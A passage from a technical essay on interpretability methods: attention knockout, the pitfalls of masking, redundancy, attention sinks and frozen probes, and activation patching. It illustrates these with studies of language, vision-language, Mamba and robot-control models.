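The last row is the same in every column. If no later token can attend to the source, its content cannot reach the probe by any route, so a score of zero is equally consistent with re-reading and relaying. It confirms only that the signal originates at $s$. Hiding the source from all later tokens is therefore a useful check, but only the narrower blocks can distinguish re-reading from relaying.

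Blocking $t$ from a relay such as $m$ is harder than blocking $t$ from the source. Researchers know where the source is because they wrote the text, but they rarely know which tokens serve as relays. They can instead stop a whole group of intermediate tokens from attending to the source while still letting $t$ attend to it. In the example, this gives $0.6x$, the same as blocking $t$ from $m$.

It also helps to record the probe's score, because accuracy alone can hide a large loss of signal. Blocking $t$ from $s$ removes 60% of the signal, but a probe that reports only the sign of its score is still right every time.

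### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which contain a subject and a relation, and the model had to supply the attribute, "Apple". They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They blocked the last token from attending either to the subject tokens or to the remaining tokens, which express the relation.

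Blocking attention in a single layer can miss an effect, because the same information may also pass between tokens in neighbouring layers. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2, which has 48, and five in GPT-J, which has 28. They moved this window through the network and recorded how much the answer's probability fell at each position.

Information about the relation reached the last token in earlier layers than information about the subject. Blocking attention to the relation tokens reduced the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, while blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced it by up to 60%. Subject information arrived in the same range of layers whether the subject opened the prompt or came later, so word order does not explain the sequence. Geva and colleagues conclude that the last token first gathers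 information about the relation and then uses it as a query to extract the attribute from the subject.

Two further experiments show what information the prompt's last token can read from the subject tokens. When Geva and colleagues blocked its attention to all the subject tokens except one in GPT-2, the prediction usually survived if the remaining token was the last of the subject, such as "Music". If a different subject token remained, the prediction typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability. They also applied the model's final output matrix to the last subject token at each layer and looked at the 50 highest-scoring words. In the upper layers, nearly half of these words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks at that token cut this share by about 88%.

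The word "Apple" is not in the prompt, so the last token cannot copy it from there. The model first adds related facts to the subject token's representation and later extracts one of them. This counts as re-reading because attention goes directly to the source, but the information it retrieves has already been processed by many layers. A knockout shows which position supplies the content, but not how much processing the model has already done there.

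Geva and colleagues also used a fixed readout under knockout, much like a frozen probe. They applied the output matrix to what each attention block added at the last token, and checked whether the top word matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, it matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it to 31.5%, so extraction evidently depends on both parts of the prompt.

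In these models, blocking the first token of a prompt does substantial damage whatever that token is, so some of the measured loss has little to do with content. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. For the relation, the drop in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The two critical ranges of layers remained, but a study that blocks the start of a text should also report results with the first token unblocked.

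Geva and colleagues found the same two stages with windows of 1 to 21 layers, and wider windows caused larger drops. The exception was a single-layer window in GPT-2, where blocking attention to the relation tokens had no significant effect. They suggest that the model processes this information over several layers.

### Images that reach the answer through the question

Those experiments blocked only connections into the last token. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues also blocked connections into the tokens in between. They asked vision-language models questions about photographs. The image tokens come first in the input, then the question, then the position where the answer begins, so image information can reach that position through the question tokens. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers. They cover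 six types of question, with connections blocked in a moving window of nine layers.

| Blocked connection | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Last token from image | Negligible for most question types |
| Last token from question | Falls by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers |
| Question from image | Falls by about 60% on average in the lowest layers, and again around layer 10 |

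The second fall around layer 10 averaged about 21% for four of the six question types and was smaller for the other two. Zhang and colleagues then split the image into patches that contain the objects relevant to the question and patches that do not. Blocking the irrelevant patches accounted for most of the early fall, and blocking the relevant ones for most of the later fall. Information about the whole scene apparently reaches the question tokens first, followed by information about the relevant objects.

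These results are close to the relay-only column of the small model. The last token hardly needs to attend to the image directly, but the question tokens do, and the last token needs to attend to the question tokens. Blocking the last token from the question does less damage than blocking the question from the image, possibly because the block covers only nine layers and the last token can read the question in the others. The comparison still favours a relay, whereas the first experiment alone would have suggested that the model barely uses the image.

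### Frozen probes under knockout

The experiments described so far mostly measured the model's answer. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, used probes instead. They studied image segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to a class such as wall, ceiling or sky. Their main model cuts an image into 576 patches, converts them into tokens with the image encoder CLIP and a small adapter network, and passes the tokens to the language model Vicuna-7B. A separate linear probe at each layer predicts the class of each patch.

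The probes' score, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes, rose from 33.2% after the adapter to 40.7% at the best layer of the language model. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether the score rose because image patches obtain information from other patches, or would have risen anyway.

Wu and colleagues picked images in which the probes confuse two classes, for example by labeling ceiling patches as sky. They then selected all the patches with one predicted label and, in every layer, blocked all image tokens from attending to them. The selected patches therefore could not attend to themselves or each other, but they could still attend to the rest of the image. The researchers reran the model and applied the frozen probes at each layer.

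Each image went through two versions of the experiment. One blocked the wrong class (sky), and the other blocked the correct class (ceiling). To combine images, they counted the patches with the wrong label $c$ at each layer relative to the number at the start,

$$r^{\ell}=\frac{n_c^{\ell}}{n_c^{0}},$$

so that a falling value means that errors are disappearing. Blocking the wrong class made them disappear faster than in the normal run. Blocking the correct class made them persist, and in some cases their number rose above the starting value. The same pattern appeared for patches wrongly labelled sky, ceiling and grass.

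Whether the probes got better or worse depended on what the hidden patches contained. This comparison is a good control, because both versions should have made the probes worse if blocking attention simply damaged the activations. Wu and colleagues conclude that correctly classified patches act as anchors that pull their neighbours towards the right label.

The improvement from blocking the wrong class is harder to interpret than the damage from blocking the correct one. When the wrong class is blocked, the patches being measured can no longer attend to themselves or each other, which could weaken their "sky" reading without any help from correct neighbours. The measure also counts a patch as fixed when its label changes from sky to wall, even if the correct label is ceiling. But the segmentation maps for individual images show fewer remaining errors, so this is unlikely to explain the whole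 improvement.

This experiment has the same scope as the last row of the small model's table. No image token can attend to the hidden patches in any layer, so the block removes both direct connections and relays within the language model. The results therefore show that a patch's reading depends on other patches, but not whether their content arrives directly or through a relay. The block also cannot undo the exchange of information between patches in CLIP, which happens before the language model begins.

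Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of adding attention connections instead of blocking them. Image tokens can normally attend only to earlier ones, so the first patch gets no information from the rest of the image. They trained a second version of the model in which image tokens attend to each other in both directions. Probe accuracy on the first patch rose from 62.0% to 76.3%, while the best overall score rose only from 40.7% to 41.2%. The two models differ in training as well as in their connections, but the large gain at the first patch fits the knockout results.

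Frozen probes can also be used with coarser interventions. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) removes whole blocks, rather than chosen connections, from models that make predictions from tables of data. Across 49 datasets, removing block 9 lowered the accuracy of the frozen probe at that layer from 0.780 to 0.451. Removing block 0 while keeping block 9 lowered it to 0.404. Content that becomes readable in one layer can therefore depend on computation in a much earlier one. But removing a whole block doesn't show whether that computation consisted of retrieving content from other positions.

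### How long the image must stay readable

Another approach is to let the model read the source for a while and then block access. If the signal survives, the model has already gathered the information it needs. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) did this with images and measured answer accuracy. The same schedule would work with a probe.

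They blocked attention from the answer tokens to the image from a chosen layer upward, or in all layers after the model had written a chosen number of answer tokens. Everything that the model had computed before the cut stayed in the cache. They defined the knockout loss as

$$\Delta = A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{blocked}},$$

the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between runs without and with the cut. Separately, they could stop the question tokens from attending to the image. When they did so, they did it in both runs, so the loss measures only what the later cut adds.

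Most experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers. In one task, the model counted objects of a given colour in simple generated scenes. When it had to answer immediately, blocking attention from the answer tokens to the image caused no observed loss of accuracy, but blocking it from the question tokens reduced accuracy if the block began below about layer 44. On photographs from the counting dataset TallyQA, blocking the question tokens reduced accuracy only if the block began below about layer 24. The question tokens had evidently gathered the image information needed for a short answer by those layers, which agrees with the relay that Zhang and colleagues found.

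When the model reasoned in writing first, it continued to depend on the image. On 50 generated scenes, blocking access to the image from the start of the response lowered the score by 24 or 28 points, depending on technical settings. Blocking it after 32 tokens still caused about two thirds of the loss seen when blocking it after the first token, and by 64 tokens the loss was small. The loss disappeared when Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction to reason but forced the model to begin with its final answer, so the instruction itself was not the cause.

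They suspected that the image is no longer needed once the text contains the necessary facts, so they tested this by adding descriptions of the scene to the prompt. A list of all the objects with their colours removed the loss. The same list without colours did not, and neither did unrelated text as long as the complete list, so length alone did not explain the effect.

In a follow-up task, the model first identified which quarter of an image contained, say, the only red triangle, and then had to count the blue objects in that quarter. Here Osaka and colleagues placed the cuts according to what the model had written, one just before it named the first colour it needed and the other once its text contained enough information to determine the count.

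| Could the question tokens read the image? | Loss before the colours appear | Loss after they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16.7 points | 0.0 points |
| No | 29.0 points | 1.4 points |

Before the colours appeared, the cached question and answer tokens were not enough to preserve accuracy, so some of the signal still came directly from the image. Afterwards, the model stayed accurate without it. The simplest explanation is that the model now reads its own sentence, which is still re-reading, but from a new source. Osaka and colleagues are more cautious, because by that point the model has also written more and may have settled on an answer. Zero loss of accuracy does not show that the image information is gone from the cache, or that the model would ignore it in an uninterrupted run.

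To check whether the early loss was just general disruption, they replaced the image's cached keys and values with those from a scene with a different correct count. This moved answers towards the new count before the colours appeared, but not afterwards. Changing an object in another quarter of the image caused a loss of only 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

Their most informative experiment for separating the effect of text from that of hidden states held the written text constant. They had the model reprocess the first 64 tokens of an answer, either with or without letting the question tokens attend to the image. These 64 answer tokens could attend to the image in both cases. They then blocked attention to the image and let the model continue.

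| Origin of the 64 tokens | Question tokens could read the image in the replay | Accuracy without the cut | Accuracy with the cut | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with access | Yes | 87% | 81% | 6 points |
| Run with access | No | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| Run without access | Yes | 83% | 67% | 16 points |
| Run without access | No | 69% | 33% | 36 points |

Within each pair the visible text was identical, yet the cut lowered the score by 8 or 20 points more when the question tokens had been processed without access to the image. The question tokens, or answer tokens that drew on them, must therefore have held useful information that was not in the transcript. This is good evidence for a relay, although the experiment does not show which tokens held the information. The last figure, 33%, is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer, so the size of that loss deserves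 less weight.

These effects vary between models. In InternVL3-14B, short answers again depended on the question tokens, while written reasoning depended on continued access to the image. But whether the question tokens had attended to the image mattered only for cuts at the start of the answer. Osaka and colleagues used only Qwen2.5-VL-32B and generated scenes for the experiments timed to the model's own statements.

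### Knockout in models with a recurrent state

Mamba models have no softmax attention to mask, and their recurrent state $S_t$ mixes contributions from all earlier tokens. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) found it difficult to remove one token's contribution at one later position, partly because a convolution with a nonlinear step also mixes tokens. They instead replaced what a token feeds into this pathway with an average over 10,000 other tokens, for ten layers at a time. This hides the token from every later position, so it cannot distinguish direct access from a relay, and the widest block in the small model has the same limitation. They acknowledge that the intervention also affects the tokens in between, so they cannot make strong claims about the last token.

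Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, found a way to block single connections. Writing out the recurrence step by step turns the output into a sum over earlier tokens. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out the direct term $D_tu_t$,

$$y_t=\sum_{j\le t}M_{t,j}\,u_j,\qquad M_{t,j}=C_t\,A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\,B_j .$$

Here $M_{t,j}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the output at $t$, like an attention weight, and not a mask. Setting it to zero removes token $j$'s contribution at $t$ but not at other positions. The other weights don't change because there is no softmax. The convolution can still carry information between neighbouring tokens.

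Endy and colleagues tested 672 factual prompts that all their models completed correctly, mostly blocking nine layers at a time. Blocking information flow from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers lowered the answer's probability in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. The relation mattered in early layers for GPT-2 but in later layers for the Mamba models. Blocking only the slowest-fading third of the recurrent state had almost the same effect as blocking everything between the subject and the last token, while blocking the fastest-fading third had little or no effect.

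When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's contribution to its own output in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This result remains unexplained, but a knockout can evidently change a model's behaviour for reasons other than missing information.

They also found that their Mamba models, including Falcon-Mamba, did not depend much on the first token, unlike GPT-2. However, *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token receives the most weight in Falcon-Mamba-7B, increasingly so in deeper layers. Both findings can be true, because a token can receive a large weight without contributing much that is needed for the answer.

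Hybrid models need both kinds of intervention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studies retrieval in hybrids such as Qwen3.5-9B, where a softmax layer fetches the requested value from the context. The experiments either remove groups of linear-attention (recurrent) layers or replace their output with output from another run. One group re-encodes token identity, and another determines which entry the softmax layer retrieves. In the terms used here, the recurrent layers supply the pointer and the softmax layer fetches the payload. Masking softmax attention alone would reveal the retrieval but not how the model selected the entry.

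## Why a blocked-attention result can mislead

The usual inference from a knockout, that a signal needed the blocked connection if and only if it disappears under the block, can be wrong in both directions. In a false negative, the block leaves the probe's reading unchanged even though the content does come from the blocked tokens. In a false positive, the block changes the reading for some reason other than missing content.

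### Detours through other tokens

Blocking only the connection from the reading position to the source leaves every route through a relay open. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter in *Back to the Question*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about one image and added five irrelevant images as distractors. The model got 2,323 questions right with the relevant image alone but wrong with the distractors present. The researchers then blocked attention to the distractors and counted how many of these answers became correct again.

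| Tokens that could not attend to the distractors | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–27 | All 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only, where the model answers | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| All text after the images | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% |
| All tokens outside the distractors | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% |

Distractor content can reach the answer even when the last token cannot attend to the distractors, because the question and instruction tokens can pick it up and pass it on. Blocking only the last token's attention would therefore suggest that distractor content hardly reaches the answer. Extending that block to all layers does not help, so the choice of layers is not the problem. The repairs appear once the question and instruction tokens are also blocked from attending to the distractors. The widest block repairs still more, presumably because some content travels through the relevant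 image's own tokens.

Even with the widest block, 24% of the failures remain. Distractor content cannot cause these, because no other token can attend to it in any layer. But the distractors still lengthen the input and shift the positions of all later tokens. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the distractors with plain black images, this model's average accuracy still fell by 2.4 points, compared with 13.1 for real distractors.

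In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately block only the direct path. To find the layers at which Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answer position draws on a particular object in an image, they block that position's attention to the object one layer at a time, and they state that indirect paths remain open. For comparison, they also replace the object's activations at one layer with the average over all image tokens, which affects every token that reads the object from that layer on.

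The two interventions had very different effects on questions that depend on finding an object. Among those the model answered correctly, the replacement lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.975, taking the worst layer for each question. The attention block lowered it by 0.074. These drops correspond to multiplying the probability by $e^{-0.975}\approx 0.38$ and $e^{-0.074}\approx 0.93$, so the model needs the object, but blocking direct access to it in any one layer does little.

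Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures on such questions mainly to the feed-forward blocks. Their evidence includes a separate test in which switching those blocks off at the answer position affected wrong answers more than right ones. The weak attention effect adds little to the case. The model could be getting the object through the question tokens or directly in a neighbouring layer. The replacement blocks both routes at once, so the comparison can't be used to tell them apart.

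### Blocks that come too late or cover too few layers

Blocking attention can miss content that arrived in a lower layer or that a neighbouring layer also fetches. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore blocked attention in one layer, in windows of three, five or seven layers, and across the whole network. If blocking all layers is destructive but blocking any one window has only a mild effect, they infer that the pathway is spread over many layers. If blocking a narrow window already causes a large drop, they treat those layers as a possible bottleneck.

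One of their models, π0.5, controls a robot. Its action tokens attend to camera images and a written instruction. On a set of long tasks, the robot normally succeeded 93.5% of the time. Blocking the action tokens from attending to the images in all layers reduced the success rate to zero, and blocking them at only the most vulnerable layer reduced it to 4%. Blocking them from attending to the text in all layers reduced it to 39%, but blocking one layer at a time left it close to normal. A study that blocked only one layer at a time would have found almost no dependence on the text.

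Cumulative blocks give more information about where content arrives. Researchers extend the block upward from the bottom layer, then separately downward from the top. The table shows what to expect if content can reach the reading position only in layers 10 and 20.

| How the content arrives | Single-layer blocks that remove it | Upward block removes it on reaching | Downward block removes it on reaching |
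|---|---|---|---|
| In layer 10 only | Layer 10 | Layer 10 | Layer 10 |
| In layers 10 and 20, and either is enough | None | Layer 20 | Layer 10 |
| In layers 10 and 20, and both are needed | Layer 10 or layer 20 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |

If the two sweeps take effect at the same layer, the content enters only at that layer. If the upward block must extend above the layer where the downward block takes effect, any one of several layers can bring the content in.

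In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) ran both sweeps with a single input vector as the source. They optimized the vector until Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce a whole passage from it, then placed it in front of that passage. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, even though the model could still read the passage. In some layers the vector received 20% to 60% of all attention, so those layers seemed a likely cause of the drop.

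The late layers with the most attention to the vector mattered very little, so attention weights would have been a poor guide to which layers to block. Blocking attention to the vector from the bottom layer upward restored normal accuracy after the first several layers. Blocking from the top downward left accuracy low until the block reached the early layers. Both sweeps suggest that the vector's influence enters in the early layers, and two other models gave the same pattern.

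### Where the blocked attention goes

Masking moves the attention weight on blocked tokens to the tokens left open. Suppose a single head puts a weight of 0.6 on the source $s$ and 0.4 on the relay $m$, and both hold $x$. The probe's score is $0.6x+0.4x=x$. If researchers mask $s$, all the weight moves to $m$ and the score is still $x$. The knockout shows no effect, although $s$ supplied 60% of the signal. In the earlier two-head example, the same mask lowered the score because the weight of the head that read $s$ could move only to a neutral token.

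More generally, let $\beta$ be the total weight on the blocked tokens, $\mu_B$ their weighted average value, and $\mu_K$ the weighted average value of the tokens that stay open. Then

$$o=\beta\mu_B+(1-\beta)\mu_K,\qquad o_{\text{masked}}=\mu_K,\qquad o-o_{\text{masked}}=\beta\,(\mu_B-\mu_K).$$

The effect depends on how the blocked tokens' average differs from that of the other tokens, and it is zero if the two are equal, however much attention the blocked tokens received. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) includes the same correction in a formula that estimates a knockout's effect on a word's score, which avoids running a separate knockout for each head and word. The formula compares the blocked tokens' influence with the average over all tokens, so a head can attend heavily to an image and still have an estimated effect near zero.

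The alternative is to keep the attention weights and set the blocked tokens' values to zero. The output then changes by $\beta\mu_B$. In the example, the score drops by $0.6x$ to $0.4x$, and this drop reflects what $s$ supplied. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares the two procedures for deleting tokens from a context and points out that rescaling the remaining weights can reduce the disturbance when kept and deleted tokens have similar values, but can also increase it. If $m$ held $-x$, for instance, the original score would be $0.2x$. Zeroing the value at $s$ would lower it to $-0.4x$, and masking $s$ would lower it further, to $-x$.

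Masking is still a reasonable choice. Gupta and colleagues prefer it because it keeps the head's output at its usual scale and changes only where the head reads from, whereas zeroing can make the output much smaller than normal. Masking also tests whether the head can work without the source, while zeroing measures how much the source contributed. Running both takes little compute. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, applied both to the first and last of π0.5's 50 action tokens. Each method changed the robot's success rate by less than four points, so their conclusion does not depend on renormalization.

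### Redundant routes and self-repair

Redundancy can also involve two separate routes, in different heads or layers, each of which is enough on its own. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 if a route is open and 0 if it is blocked. The signal is then

$$1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2),$$

which stays at 1 until both are blocked. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the losses from the single blocks and $E_{12}$ the loss from the double block, the useful quantity is $E_{12}-E_1-E_2$. It is 1 in this case, 0 if each route contributes its own share independently, and $-1$ if the signal needs both routes.

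The replay experiment by Osaka and colleagues has the right design for this calculation. With answer tokens from the run with access to the image, blocking the rest of the answer from the image lowered the score by 6 points, and blocking the question tokens from the image lowered it by 7. Blocking both lowered it by 21 points, compared with the 13 expected if the contributions were independent. Direct access and the relay can partly replace each other, so blocking only one understates how much the model relies on the image.

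Huynh and colleagues did not report the corresponding combination, in which the question tokens are cut off from the distractors but the last token can still read the distractors. Their block on the text includes the last token. The results prove that a detour exists, but they don't show that the direct route is unused, since it might take over if only the detour were closed.

Researchers first found this problem when they removed whole components from models. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the end. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads, which they named backup name movers, did part of the copying instead. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla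 7B and named it the Hydra effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied this kind of compensation, also called self-repair, more systematically in 2024 and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have one explanation.

A newer measurement suggests that much of this compensation is not a reaction to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four language models statements to judge as true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. They then changed the core's activation in steps instead of deleting it. At a dose of $\lambda=1$ it had its normal value, at $\lambda=0$ the midpoint between its values for the true and false versions of the statement, and at $\lambda=-1$ its value for the opposite version. For each later unit they measured its contribution $E$ to the verdict and fitted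 a straight line,

$$E(\lambda)=a+\gamma\lambda .$$

Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses of later units changed roughly linearly with dose, whereas a backup that switches on when the core fails would stay flat and then rise past some threshold. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at held-out doses, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A unit with a negative slope, which they call a counterweight, works against the core even in a normal run, and this effect weakens as the core's signal does.

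Suppose the core adds 10 to the score for the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 3, for a total of 7. If researchers remove the core's signal, the counterweight also stops subtracting, and the score falls from 7 to 0. The measured loss of 7 understates the core's contribution of 10, even though no other component has replaced it.

In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. This is a fairly strong case for reinterpreting the early findings on backup heads, but it comes from only one other task, and the main experiments concern a single verdict read at a single token. They also intervene on neurons, not attention connections. It is an open question whether straight lines would describe the response to an attention knockout. Researchers could test this by subtracting increasing finite amounts from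 the attention scores instead of setting them to $-\infty$ at once.

Testing ten possible routes in pairs takes 45 double blocks, and none of them removes a signal that has three sufficient routes. It takes fewer runs to close all suspected routes together, confirm that the signal disappears, and then reopen them one at a time. A route that restores the signal by itself is sufficient, even if blocking it alone had no effect.

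### Activations the probe has never seen

The errors so far mostly hide a real dependence, but a frozen probe can also fail when the content is still there, because it was trained on unmasked runs. Suppose the masked model represents $x$ as clearly as before, but the mask shifts all activations in a way that lowers the probe's score from $x$ to $x-2$. The score is then $-1$ for $x=+1$ and $-3$ for $x=-1$. A probe that classifies by the sign of the score always predicts $-1$, and its accuracy drops to 50% on a balanced test. The two scores are still as far apart as before, so refitting the constant $b$ would restore perfect accuracy.

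Researchers can guard against this by reporting the distance between the two classes' average scores alongside accuracy. They can also retrain the probe on masked runs and test it on new ones. If the retrained probe succeeds where the frozen one failed, the mask changed the form of the content without removing it. But a retrained probe may pick up a faint trace that the original probe never used, so both results are worth reporting.

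Shi and colleagues prevented π0.5's image and instruction tokens from attending to each other while the model processed its input. Success on the long tasks fell from 93.5% to zero. When they also stopped the action tokens from attending to the text, success rose to 71.5%. The second block only removes more information, so missing information cannot explain the zero, and the zero does not prove that the robot needs the combined image and text information. The first block probably left the text tokens in an abnormal state that misled the action tokens. The effect is not general, since adding the second block made success slightly or clearly worse on the three other task sets, and the researchers do not explain it.

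Control blocks help researchers estimate how much damage blocking attention does in general. Researchers can block the same number of randomly chosen connections in the same layers, or a span of equal length elsewhere in the text. In π0.5, Shi and colleagues found that stopping the action tokens from attending to the instruction lowered the score by 1.3 points on average, compared with 95.9 for the images. The drop for the images is evidently not just a general effect of blocking attention.

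Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, applied the same kind of control to the text itself. They replaced articles, prepositions or punctuation before a target word, then compared the damage with that of replacing the same number of random content words. Replacing prepositions in OPT-1.3B did more damage than the control at 16 of 21 distances, while replacing punctuation in GPT-2 did more at none of 20. Estimates from repeat runs with the same settings differed by up to a factor of two, so one random control is not enough.

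A control span with the same number of tokens as the source can also differ from it in role. In a further test on π0.5, Zheng and colleagues kept the attention weights but gave the first and last action tokens the value directions from another scene. Success fell by 3 to 7 points. The same change to two tokens inside the sequence lowered it by 28.4 points. However, the robot carries out only the first five actions before it plans again, so both inside tokens directly determined a movement, but only one of the end tokens did. A good control span should resemble the source in position, function and the attention it normally receives.

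Attention sinks need separate treatment. A sink is a token, typically the first, that attracts a lot of attention but has a small value, so it adds little to the output. Suppose a head puts 0.8 on a sink with value 0, 0.1 on a source with value $x$ and 0.1 on a neutral token. Its output is $0.1x$. Blocking the sink raises the other two weights to 0.5 each and the output to $0.5x$. The head now writes the source's content five times as strongly as in the runs used to train the probe.

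Sinks may explain some puzzling figures in the studies above. Blocking π0.5's action tokens from all text lowered its score by about 14 points on average over the four task sets, but blocking them from the instruction alone lowered it by only 1.3. Much of the difference may come from blocking the start-of-sequence marker, which is the sink in this model. Huynh and colleagues also tested a mask that stops image tokens from attending to anything before their own image. In layers 9 to 17, it turned 57% of the answers that had been right despite the distractors into wrong ones, compared with 5% for their block between distractors and text. Because the mask cuts image tokens off from the first token and the system prompt as well as from earlier images, the damage does not show that exchange between images is valuable.

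The simplest remedy is to leave the first token open, as Geva and colleagues did in their follow-up tests. Setting a sink's value vector to zero leaves the attention weights on other tokens unchanged, but it can still change the model's behavior. When Zheng and colleagues zeroed the value vector of π0.5's start marker, the robot's success rate rose by 13.2 points in one run and 6.0 in another.

### False negatives and false positives

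| Result of the block | What may have happened | Type of error | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Content reaches the probe through a relay | False negative | Also block the intermediate tokens from the source |
| No change | Content arrived in a lower layer, or another layer fetches it | False negative | Wider windows, and cumulative blocks from both ends |
| No change | Attention moved to tokens with the same content | False negative | Set the source's values to zero and keep the weights |
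| No change | A second route is sufficient | False negative | Block the routes together, then reopen each one |
| Small loss | The opposition of later units fades along with the signal | Underestimate | Vary the strength of the intervention |
| Signal lost | The mask altered the activations but kept the content | False positive | Retrain the probe under the mask, and block matched control spans |
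| Signal lost or amplified | The block covered an attention sink | False positive | Leave the first token open |

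## Swapping whole activations between two runs

Blocking attention removes information, which puts the model in an abnormal state and causes several of the errors above. Activation patching replaces information instead. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy an activation from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and measure how far the recipient's result moves towards the donor's.

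### The procedure and its two directions

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure with three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and researchers store its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes a similar prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but researchers replace one activation with the corresponding one stored from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation evidently matters for the answer.

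The usual measure is the recovered share of the difference between the two runs:

$$R=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{recipient}}}{D_{\text{donor}}-D_{\text{recipient}}} .$$

Here $D$ is any score that separates the two texts. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" before the softmax. With a frozen probe, $D$ can be the probe's score. A recovery of 0 means the patch left $D$ unchanged, and 1 means it moved $D$ all the way to the donor's value.

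Researchers can patch clean activations into a corrupted run, or corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these are different tests. The first shows whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the second shows whether it is necessary to maintain it. The results differ when content arrives by two routes, for example from the source and from a relay.

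| Patch | Either route is enough | Both routes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one route in a corrupted run | Signal returns | No change |
| Corrupt one route in a clean run | No change | Signal lost |

Researchers who only corrupt would conclude in the first case that neither route matters, the same false negative that redundancy causes in knockouts.

### Why a swap at the reading position is not enough

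In the small model, the relay $m$ copies $x$ from the source $s$ in layer 1, and the two heads at $t$ read $s$ and $m$ in layer 2. Suppose $x=+1$ in the donor and $x=-1$ in the recipient. Replacing the recipient's whole state at $t$ after layer 2 with the donor's flips the probe's score from −1 to +1. This happens whatever share of the signal came through the relay, because the probe reads the replaced vector, which already contains the sum of both routes.

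Patching other positions and depths provides the missing information. If we patch only $s$ with the donor's state after layer 1, head A reads +1 while head B still reads the old copy at $m$. The score is $0.6-0.4=0.2$, and the recovery is $(0.2+1)/2=0.6$. The full sweep follows.

| Patched position | Embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| $m$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
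| $t$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle column shows whether the signal is re-read or relayed, which the probe alone could not show. With re-reading only, the column would contain 1 for $s$ and 0 for $m$, and with relaying only, 0 for $s$ and 1 for $m$. A zero for $m$ would mean that $t$ takes nothing from $m$, though $m$ could still hold a copy. The shares in each column add up to one because this model is linear, but they may not in a real model.

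Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, ran such a sweep for the source position. In the question "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the states at "Italy" with those at "France" from another prompt. Each model had a clear transition point. Replacing the states below it changed the answer to "Paris", but replacing them in roughly the top third of the layers left the answer as "Rome", because the necessary information from "Italy" had already reached other tokens. The sweep covers only the source position, so it doesn't show whether that information went directly to the last token or passed through another token first.

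Merin patched both ends of a similar route in Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts that ask for the capital of the country where a given city lies, without naming the country. In layers 4 to 12, replacing the state at the city's last token with the state from a city in another country switched the answer to that country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. A simple readout at the prompt's last token identified the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 on, but replacing the whole state there had no effect on the answer up to layer 20. So the model computed the country at the city's token and still depended on that token, and a probe at the last token would have read a copy that the answer did not need.

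### Patching one path at a time

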